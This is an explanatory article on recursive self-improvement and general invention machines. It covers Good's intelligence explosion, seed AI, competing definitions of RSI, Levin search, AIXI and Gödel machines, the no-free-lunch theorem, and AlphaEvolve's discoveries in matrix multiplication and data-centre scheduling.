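# Recursive self-improvement and the general invention machine: AI that takes any goal and environment and discovers inventions

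## What is a machine that invents, and how is it tied to self-improvement?

A general invention machine is a system that takes any stated goal and any environment where it can try things out, and searches for inventions that meet the goal. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement that makes a system better at making the next improvement. People discuss the two together because an inventing machine is itself an invention. If a machine can design a drug or an engine on request, somebody can also ask it for a better inventing machine, then ask that machine for a better one still. The idea is more than sixty years old, and companies now use it to raise money.

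Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of the software company Salesforce who now runs a start-up called Recursive, offers an unusually explicit current version of this idea. In a July 2026 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make "pretty much all future inventions" for humanity. The machine would propose an idea, implement it as an experiment, validate the result, and use what it learned to guide the next proposal. Socher thinks nearly every science already works this way, so one machine could serve physics, medicine and economics.

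Four foundations would support the cycle, with a swarm of AI agents working across them. The machine learns what people have already invented from existing knowledge, and how the world behaves from measurement data. Simulations cover what nobody can yet measure. Physical laboratories run real experiments when the other sources have failed or a finished result needs a last test. Socher puts great weight on simulation. He holds that whatever you can simulate, you can verify, and that AI can solve whatever you can verify. That is plausible for a computer chip but much less so for a national economy, which nobody can simulate well enough to settle whether a proposal works.

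Socher plans to master AI research first and then turn to the other sciences, partly because of what happened in language research. Researchers once wrote grammatical features by hand, and their programs improved when neural networks learned the features instead. He expects the same gain from automating the researcher. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that he had also given a practical reason at Davos in January: "AI is code, and AI can code." He has a stake in being right, since his company launched with $650 million from investors, according to NDTV.

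### The parts of an inventing machine

Suppose an engineer needs a satellite antenna made from one bent wire that fits inside a ten-centimetre cube and sends a usable signal in every upward direction. That requirement is the *goal*. The engineer has a program that computes the radio field around a wire from its shape. This simulator is the *environment*, the term for whatever the system acts on and gets results from.

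To turn the simulated field into a score, the engineer adds a short routine that reads the signal strength in a hundred directions and returns the weakest reading. The routine is the *evaluator*, and the number it returns is the *reward*, which the system tries to raise. The last part is the *search*. A simple search might describe each wire by eight bend angles, start from fifty random wires, simulate them all, keep the ten best, alter their angles slightly to make forty new ones, and repeat. After thousands of rounds, it may find a crooked shape that no engineer would have drawn.

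The search procedure is not specific to antennas. With a program runner in place of the simulator and a test suite in place of the signal routine, much the same procedure can search for software. An invention machine could be general in this sense, although random changes like those made to the antenna's list of angles would be a hopeless way to find a large program. Current systems have a language model propose the candidates. They also have a *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent, meaning a system that acts, observes the result and acts again.

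The evaluator deserves the most suspicion, because it may not measure what the engineer wants. The engineer wants an antenna that works in orbit, while the evaluator measures a simulated wire in empty space. If the simulator leaves out the satellite's metal body, the search can find a wire that scores very well but fails when attached to the satellite. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, in which a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, and some evaluator defines "better". The survey uses *verifier* only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and *judge* for those without one, such as a language model grading an essay.

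### Asking the machine for a better machine

The candidate can also be an inventing machine instead of the wire, such as the code of a system that designs antennas. The environment is then a computer that runs this code on twenty antenna problems, and the evaluator returns the average quality of the resulting antennas. A search over such candidates is a search for a better searcher. This substitution is the whole link between invention and self-improvement. It requires no new kind of machinery, but it does require much more computing, because scoring a single candidate now means running an entire search.

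In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine". An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

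Good assumes a machine that outdoes every individual at everything, including machine design, so the first step of the explosion follows almost by definition. That step is a little less certain than Good suggests, because large groups design computers, and a machine could surpass any one engineer without surpassing the industry that built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked how such a machine might start from something weaker. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) proposed a "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. At first the programmers would do nearly all the improving, while the AI worked on small parts of itself using simple performance measures that they supplied. The AI would do more of the improving as it came to understand more of its own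 design. Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI."

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem arrived at automated discovery by considering the limits of human researchers. In Socher's account of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem argues that science grows exponentially and the supply of scientists cannot keep up. Each new specialty spreads them thinner, until the shortage halts the growth, unless machines take over the work of discovery. Socher uses this argument to justify his own project, but Lem's thinking fits poorly with the self-improvement half of it. In the introduction to the English edition, the translator Joanna Zylinska cites a critic who finds Lem rejecting the assumption that a growth in reason automatically brings a better capacity for design.

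Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A general invention machine is possible. For any goal that people can state, and any environment in which a system can try out its attempts, the machine finds inventions that meet the goal.
2. "A better inventing machine" is such a goal. An inventing machine consists of code, trained weights and hardware, all of which another machine can redesign, and some evaluator can tell a better one from a worse one.
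3. Therefore the machine can invent a better inventing machine.
4. The successor is better at this same task of inventing inventing machines, and not merely at designing antennas or drugs.
5. Each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the process never runs short of something it cannot supply for itself, such as computing hardware or experimental results.
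6. Therefore capability grows at an increasing pace until it is far beyond the human level.
7. Skill at inventing inventing machines carries over to medicine, energy and every other field.
8. Therefore inventions of every kind follow quickly.

Statements 3, 6 and 8 are conclusions. People dispute all the others, to very different degrees.

The word "any" is a problem in premise 1, because some goals cannot be stated exactly and others cannot be tested in any available environment. The self-improvement part of the argument does not need "any", since a system that could invent only better AI would be enough for statements 3 to 6. Socher's plan relies on this. He would start with the one field where the machine can work on itself, and count on premise 7 to extend it to other fields.

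Few people deny the first half of premise 2, that software can rewrite software. The second half requires an evaluator of inventing ability in general, which is a demanding requirement. A system's score on twenty antenna problems is weak evidence of how it would do with vaccines. Chen and colleagues found that the evaluator was the recurring bottleneck across their survey. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where no program can.

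J. S. Hall argues against premise 4. If human intelligence can, given time, build an artificial mind equal to a human one, that mind could then build another at the same level, but this doesn't imply that either mind can improve itself without limit. The explosion also requires that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a claim that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010 and that Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

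Most of economists' doubts are about premise 5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop, and their models express this as a condition on measurable quantities. They also question premise 7, because AI could become very good at the narrow skills that speed up AI research while improving much less at the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy.

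### Improving a system, and improving the improver

Much of the confusion about self-improvement comes from treating achievements of very different difficulty as the same. One such achievement is improving another system. Socher's company had its machine work on nanochat, a small language model that trains in about five minutes. The machine found changes that improved the model, but did not change itself. Socher calls such work "autoresearch" and distinguishes it from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system recognises its own shortcomings, has access to all its own machinery, from training to scaffold, and updates all of it in its next version.

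A system can also improve itself once and then stop. For example, an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the faster compiler applies the same routines as the old one. Yudkowsky used compilers to illustrate the lowest stage of self-improvement, in which a fixed set of routines runs out of improvements it can find.

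Improving the ability to improve is a stronger condition, and Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a test for it in *From Grind to Grasp*. A system shows positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build can make a similar-sized improvement with less work than the system itself needed, or a bigger one with the same resources and information. Suppose system A uses 1,000 hours of computing to produce B, which is 5 per cent better at some task. If B can produce a comparable advance in 800 hours, there has been recursive gain. If B needs 1,200 hours, there has been none, even though B is better than A and B's successor will be better still. For RSI, Sunehag requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next.

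The test measures work rather than time because a laboratory that doubles its computers every year can produce improvements faster and faster even while each one takes more work than the last. Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He calls the growth of human knowledge weak because, although it has accelerated for thousands of years as knowledge made further knowledge easier to acquire, the brains doing the work stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the intelligence that produces them. Accelerating AI progress therefore does not, by itself, show that any system is improving its ability to improve.

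Whether a system improves itself depends on what counts as the "self". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of recursive improvement can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and need not be one AI rewriting its own code. When a model helps to train its replacement, it improves a different model, but the laboratory as a whole improves itself. Sunehag asks for the boundary of the self to be fixed before any comparison, which seems the only way to keep the question from changing halfway through.

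### What people mean by "RSI"

With so many choices open, the meaning of the term has drifted. A research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, finds that people agree RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some apply the term to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and still others require full autonomy. The table adds two stricter research definitions to the usages METR found.

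| What has to happen | Who uses the term this way | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities feed back into model improvement at all | Karpathy, Patel and Musk, according to METR | How strong the feedback is, and how much people still do |
| The feedback produces super-exponential growth | Lambert, according to METR | Whether people still take part |
| An AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy | Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, according to METR | Whether progress speeds up |
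| Successive systems make comparable improvements with less work | Sunehag | How fast progress runs in calendar time |
| The system also changes the criteria of improvement, with no fixed outside evaluator ("open-ended" RSI) | Chen and colleagues | Whether anybody else would call the result better |

Cunningham records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic definition, later distinguished two senses of RSI. In the "maximalist" sense, a system designs its own successor, and in the "prosaic" sense, the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

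Autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. A system could design its successor with no human help but take longer each time, while a laboratory full of people could speed up every year because its models keep getting more useful to them. Cunningham and colleagues criticise some writers for treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for acceleration. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term and use *self-sustaining acceleration* instead, in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs.

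"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Good used it for runaway growth that leaves human intelligence far behind. The economists' paper uses it in a mathematical sense, for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. The publisher's description of *The Eureka Machine* (Socher, 2026) forecasts a superintelligence that improves itself until it meets theoretical upper bounds, which could fit Good's meaning but not the mathematical one.

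Whether the nanochat experiment counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how the term is defined. Socher said that many people already think it does, and he conceded that it is "kind of a weak form", but he did not consider it the real thing.

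## Can "any goal in any environment" be defined exactly?

"Any goal in any environment" can be defined exactly if a program can check or score the goal and a computer could in principle simulate the environment. Since the 1970s, a handful of researchers have defined machines that handle every problem of this kind and proved theorems about how well those machines perform. The machines would need far too much computing to be useful as they stand, but they show what premise 1 of the argument would require and which goals and environments "any" can cover.

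### Trying every program

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin studied problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a short proof of a theorem. His paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) states, in one sentence and without proof, that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a small added term. In a later memoir, *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought this result too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov agreed to support the paper only if Levin added a second result, which became part of the foundation of the theory of NP-completeness.

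The algorithm runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one prints. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the schedule. A program *p* whose code is ℓ(p) bits long receives a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share. If *p* solves the problem, the whole search finishes within

2^ℓ(p) × (running time of *p* + time to check its answer).

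The bound holds for every program *p* that solves the problem, including the best one, and nobody has to know *p* in advance. The relevant length is the program's rather than the answer's, which matters because a short program can print a very long answer.

Suppose the program needs a microsecond to produce its answer and have it checked. If it is 20 bits long, universal search multiplies that time by about a million, so the search takes a second. If it is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30 and the search could take 40 million billion years. A hundred bits is roughly a dozen characters of text, and few useful programs are that short.

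Hutter found a way to avoid the multiplication. His algorithm spends 10 per cent of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit, 10 per cent calculating those limits, and 80 per cent running the program with the best limit so far. On large problems it is only about five times slower than the fastest program that provably works, provided the time limits are quick to calculate. But it also has a fixed start-up time, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof. Hutter also concedes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, which include many of the goals people would give an inventing machine.

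Learning is a more practical way to shorten the search. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend the theory from programs to language-model agents, again only for tasks with a checker. They prove that the largest possible speed-up from training depends on how much information the training data share with the solution, and that each shared bit can halve the search. If the data supply 70 of the 100 bits, the search shrinks from 40 million billion years to about 18 minutes. On this account, training on a library of mathematics lets a model find a proof in a usable amount of time, although blind enumeration would also find it eventually. Achille and Soatto therefore want to measure success per unit of computing, since a large enough model with a checker could otherwise score well by brute force without learning anything that helps with other tasks.

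### Acting in an unknown world

For many goals, a program can't check an answer immediately. A robot, for example, has to act, see what happens and act again, in a world whose rules it may not know. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an ideal agent for this situation. In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a reward.

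The reward alone specifies the goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend this choice by comparing it to training an animal, which always wants treats but can be given them for any trick. The comparison is fair, but it replaces "any goal" with "any reward signal", so if the goal is a drug that works, somebody still has to build an evaluator that scores how well each candidate works.

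AIXI deals with its ignorance of the world by considering every program that could be the environment. It scores each policy *p*, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, by

score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over programs q.

Here *q* is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. V(p, q) is the total reward that *p* would collect, up to some horizon, if *q* were the real world. The sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly what the agent has seen so far. AIXI takes the first action of the highest-scoring policy, observes the result, removes the programs that would have given a different result, and recalculates.

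Legg and Hutter use nearly the same sum to measure the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over environments μ.

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence. The environments μ are all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor in giving the simpler ones more. Intelligence tests make the same assumption. Anyone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 prefers a simple rule to a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well but continues with 58.

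To apply both formulas to a toy case, suppose only two worlds are possible, each with two levers and ten pulls. World A has a 3-bit program, and every pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 while the right lever gives nothing. World B has a 5-bit program, and the rewards are swapped. The weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 for A and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031 for B.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted score |
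|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Left first, then whichever lever pays | 1 | 0.9 | 0.153 |
| Right first, then whichever lever pays | 0.9 | 1 | 0.144 |

AIXI follows the third policy. If the first pull gives no reward, it rules out world A and pulls the right lever nine times. The last column is also each policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence in this two-world universe. The policies that adapt score higher than the specialists.

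Suppose instead that the first pull fixes all the later rewards. The agent can no longer learn from a mistake, and whichever lever it pulls, there is a world in which it gets nothing. Hutter calls this example "HeavenHell" and uses it to show that no agent, AIXI included, can do well in every environment, however much computing power it has. An inventor in the open world faces the same limit because some experiments are irreversible.

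The example also shows why the reference machine matters. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in another language world B might have the 3-bit program and world A the 5-bit one. AIXI would then start with the right-hand lever, and that mistake would lose it 0.1 in the first game and everything in the second. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the choice of machine, because changing it changes program lengths by at most a constant. But each extra bit halves a world's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

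Jan Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), how badly AIXI can behave under some choices of reference machine. One can choose a machine whose shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a particular routine leads to hell. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it expects some reward from it, and never finds out that the hell does not exist. A curiosity bonus might make it check, but would be disastrous in a world where the hell is real. The paper also undermines one of the main results in AIXI's favour, its Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy has that property when the class of environments includes all computable ones. The intelligence measure also depends on the reference machine. If the two program lengths in the toy case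 are swapped, "always right" becomes more intelligent than "always left".

Nobody can compute AIXI, because its formula requires knowing which of infinitely many programs would have produced the history so far. Some of those programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general procedure can tell them apart from programs that are just slow. The Legg–Hutter measure is also computable only in the limit, so Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finds it hard to turn into a practical test.

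Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. In a set-up phase, it searches through proofs to find programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In every cycle, it runs all of these programs, up to 2^l of them, and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. Each action therefore takes about t · 2^l steps, a slowdown of about 10^2400 for programs of only a thousand bytes. An earlier paper by Hutter, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), explains that the ideal would be an agent that matches every rival within the same time limit *t*, but that such an agent may not exist.

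### A machine that rewrites itself when it has a proof

Universal search and AIXItl never change their own method, so they pay these enormous factors for ever. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that could remove them by rewriting itself. It needs a formal statement of what counts as an improvement, which Schmidhuber calls the utility function. A typical one is

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

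The state *s* is the entire content of the machine's memory, including its software, and *Env* is the state of the environment. The *r* terms are the rewards from now until *T*, the expected end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value of their sum given *s* and *Env*. Because *s* includes the software, the function also assigns a value to having different software.

1. Its designers load an ordinary problem-solving program, which runs for a fixed share of the time. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever they know about the environment, the utility function, and the starting software itself.
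2. The remaining time goes to a proof searcher. It tries out small programs that write proofs, and can share time among them by a version of Levin's scheme. These programs can extend a proof only by valid steps, such as citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the machine's memory contains.
3. A proof-writing program can also write a candidate rewrite, *switchprog*, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function.
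4. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement: that utility will be higher if the machine runs *switchprog* now than if it carries on searching.
5. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*. Until then it leaves its software alone.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that a machine like this won't take a small gain if a larger one is worth waiting for. In step 4, the machine compares switching now with carrying on searching, which includes every better rewrite the search would go on to find. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that none of those rewrites is worth the wait. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm and shops that close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the perfect route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than thinking further, and it can improve the route another evening.

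The theorem assumes that somebody can state the utility function formally and that the axioms do not contradict one another. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, and a machine with wrong axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. The machine is also optimal only relative to what it can prove with its axioms, its resources and its first proof searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove.

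That condition is the main reason the machine has remained a design. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementation existed yet and that one would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classed the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that are not computationally feasible. Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but somebody would still have to write axioms from which the benefit of a rewrite follows. This might be easy for a change that makes one subroutine run twice as fast, but nobody knows how to do it for a change to the weights of a neural network that acts in the open world.

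Schmidhuber is not very troubled by this. In a shorter paper, also titled *Gödel Machines*, he argues that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often test a change and adopt it without being able to prove that it is an improvement. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proofs, despite its name.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to show that a general inventor is impossible. Suppose each of three designs, A, B and C, either works or fails, giving eight possible sets of results. If an inventor tests A and it works, four possibilities remain. B works in two of them and C works in two, so the result doesn't help the inventor choose what to test next. The same is true if A fails. Every order of testing, even one that adapts to earlier results, finds a working design within two tests in six of the eight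 cases.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the general version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). For any finite set of candidates, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems therefore does worse than guessing on others, by enough to cancel the gain.

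So no machine can beat guessing on average over all conceivable problems, and anyone who means that by "any goal in any environment" is mistaken. But nearly all of those problems are noise, and no human engineer could beat guessing on them either. With a thousand designs there are 2^1000 possible sets of results, and fewer than one in a million of these can be described in under 980 bits. Real problems are not drawn uniformly from this collection. When an engineer bends an antenna wire slightly, the signal usually changes slightly too, and the antenna search depends on that regularity.

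Universal search does not conflict with the theorem either. Levin's bound holds for each problem separately, but on a patternless problem the shortest successful program has to contain the answer, and the factor 2^ℓ(p) then makes the search about as slow as trying every answer. The theorem does have a consequence for self-improvement that the usual reply tends to omit. If no machine is a better inventor on average over all problems, then "a better inventing machine" is undefined until someone chooses the problems. Every evaluator depends on such a choice, including the one with the twenty antenna problems, and the machine can then improve only at the kinds of problem chosen, unless they have something in common with the rest.

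### Is there a threshold for unlimited self-improvement?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether some level of ability would let a system keep improving itself without limit. Computing has a similar threshold. A pocket calculator can do only what its makers built into it, but any machine above a fairly modest level of complexity can run every program, given enough time and memory. Hall calls the hypothetical equivalent for learning "universality". He objects to premise 4 because a mind able to build its equal need not be able to improve without limit, but this objection leaves open whether a threshold for learning exists.

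Chimpanzees provide some evidence against recursive self-improvement, because they learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they try. Early self-improving programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko started promisingly but then stalled. Another argument, related to the no-free-lunch theorem, is that a system needs strong assumptions, or biases, to learn quickly, and these restrict what it can learn.

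On the other side, Hall points out that evolution faced the same problem as Lenat's programs and should have stalled at single-celled life, but did not. He finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a community can try many different sets of assumptions until one fits some part of reality. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community is at least one example of it.

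This is a good answer to the argument from bias, but it is less persuasive about unlimited improvement. Science has not reached a ceiling so far, but it has had a growing supply of people, instruments and money from outside, which an isolated machine would lack.

Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than some writers feared, because it would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which now looks wrong because programming was one of the first skills at which language models became useful. The community may also be easier to assemble than he thought, because anyone with one trained model and enough computers can run thousands of copies. But Hall's argument depends on a community whose members start from different assumptions, and copies of one model share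 the same assumptions.

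## How do today's systems search for inventions?

Today's systems test only programs that a language model proposes, so a few thousand attempts can be enough, whereas universal search runs every possible program and is far too slow to use. A person supplies the goal and the evaluator, and the system alternates between proposing programs and scoring them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. Researchers have been searching for discoveries by altering programs since the 1970s.

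### From random changes to informed ones

Douglas Lenat's AM, written in the mid-1970s, searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It began with about a hundred notions from set theory, each a short program in the language Lisp, and altered and combined them using some 250 rules of thumb. AM rediscovered the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat blamed the fixed rules, so his next program, Eurisko, could alter its rules as well. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it too stopped making progress. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that a short Lisp definition is so close to a mathematical one that a small change often gives another meaningful concept, but that as the definitions grew longer, nearly every change gave nonsense.

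John Koza's genetic programming, developed from the late 1980s, kept a population of programs, scored them, and bred the better ones by swapping randomly chosen branches of their code. The method had some success with formulas and schedules. But people had to write the rules for altering code, and as Novikov and colleagues point out, such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a particular field.

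Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced those rules with a language model in 2023. The model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) credits FunSearch with new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid you can choose with no three in a line. FunSearch could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples, and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with a stronger model.

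Language models added informed proposals to the search. A model trained on a great deal of code and mathematics mostly suggests changes that an expert might try. This shortens the search, an effect that Achille and Soatto's theory attributes to training.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that learns to classify images. The user provides a complete program and puts marker comments around the parts that may change, which in this example are the neural network's design and training settings. Everything outside the markers stays fixed, including the function that runs the program and returns its scores. The starting code has to run, but it can be as simple as a one-line function that returns a constant.

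The system stores scored programs in a database. Each round, it draws a parent from the database, plus a few other programs as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2 per cent of the images correctly and an older program 79.6 per cent. The language model writes that the parent's network has only three processing blocks and would benefit from more capacity. It then returns an edit, which lists passages of old code and their replacements. This edit adds three blocks and switches to a training algorithm that discourages overfitting. A random change would almost never do this, because several lines have to change at once and still work together.

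The advice may still be bad, so the system applies the edit and tests the result, called the child. It starts with small, quick tests, and only children that do well go on to harder ones. This leaves enough computing time to test a promising child for as much as 100 hours. AlphaEvolve originally used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for most of the proposals and a stronger, slower one for occasional better ones.

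The next parent is not always the program with the highest score, because a search that only ever edits its current best soon gets stuck. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, where the kind might be a range of program lengths, and the other keeps several populations apart so that they develop differently. In outline, the whole procedure is this:

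```
database = [starting program, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = choose from database
    prompt = task + parent + inspirations + all their scores
    edit = language model's reply to prompt
    child = parent with edit applied
    if child passes the cheap tests:
        add child to database with its full score
return the best program in database
```

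Novikov and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see which ones matter. The results got worse when the model always edited the starting program instead of later versions of it, when the prompt left out background on the problem, and when a single small model proposed every change.

### One problem across many generations

A problem in analysis shows how scores improve over a long search. Take a function that is never negative and is zero outside an interval of length 1/2. Slide its mirror image across it, and at each position add up the products of the two heights. The score is the largest such total divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians want to know how low the score can go because the answer bears on how large a set of whole numbers can be when no two pairs in it have the same sum.

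If the function consists of *n* equally wide steps with heights a₁ to aₙ, the evaluator is one line of arithmetic:

score = 2n × (largest sum of aᵢaⱼ over pairs with the same i + j) ÷ (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

A single flat step scores 2. Two steps with heights 2 and 1 give the sums 4, 4 and 1, so they score 4 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 1.778. A third step of height 0.75 lowers the score to 1.707. More steps in the same pattern bring the score towards π/2, about 1.571. Georgiev and colleagues note that a numerical search with just ten steps can score below π/2, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum.

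Here AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good heights, rather than editing the heights itself. Each program gets the best function so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it, and is scored by the best function it returns. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of functions. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early on, while programs that fine-tune tend to do so later.

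| Function | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One flat step | 2.000 |
| Two steps, heights 2 and 1 | 1.778 |
| Three steps, heights 2, 1 and 0.75 | 1.707 |
| Explicit formula, once conjectured to be the best | 1.571 |
| Best result of human-designed numerical searches | about 1.510 |
| AlphaEvolve, first record | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve, improved construction | 1.5040 |
| AlphaEvolve, after a hint about a better method | 1.5032 |

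The researchers supplied the hint by telling AlphaEvolve about a technique from the earlier human work for choosing which way to adjust a function. AlphaEvolve's total gain over that work is less than half a per cent, and the true minimum could still be as low as 1.28, the best proven lower bound. With the least expensive model, though, beating the human record cost only a few dollars in model calls.

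### What the search has found

The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It again evolved search programs, and it took 15 edits to reach the successful one. One edit added a penalty that pushes the numbers in a solution towards whole numbers and halves. The evaluator rounds them to such values before checking the solution, so that it doesn't accept an approximate answer as exact. AlphaEvolve beat the record for 14 matrix sizes and equalled it for others, including 3×3 and 5×5.

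For very large matrices, theorists care about the exponent ω, where the work grows roughly as the matrix size to the power ω. The 48-multiplication method gives an exponent of about 2.79, far above the 2.371339 that theorists had already reached by other means. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered that figure to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), using AlphaEvolve to refine the final optimiser. By October OpenAI had proved a bound of 2.25, a drop about 750 times as large. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) reports that the proof used new ideas. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) adds that the proof established the bound without constructing the algorithm, so a system that scores programs by running them would have had no program to run.

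In Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve worked on the rule that decides which machine gets a new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the rest of its capacity. Let *c* and *m* be the shares of a machine's free processing power and free memory that the job would take up. The rule AlphaEvolve found gives the machine the priority

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A machine on which the job would take half of the processing power and half of the memory gets −3. A machine on which it would take 20 per cent of the processing power and 80 per cent of the memory gets −5.25, so the job goes to the first machine. The last two terms penalise lopsided use, which strands capacity. AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, and the engineers then tested it on recent workloads not used to develop it. In use, the rule recovers on average 0.7 per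 cent of Google's computing resources. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, which is better evidence that the rule works than a high simulated score alone.

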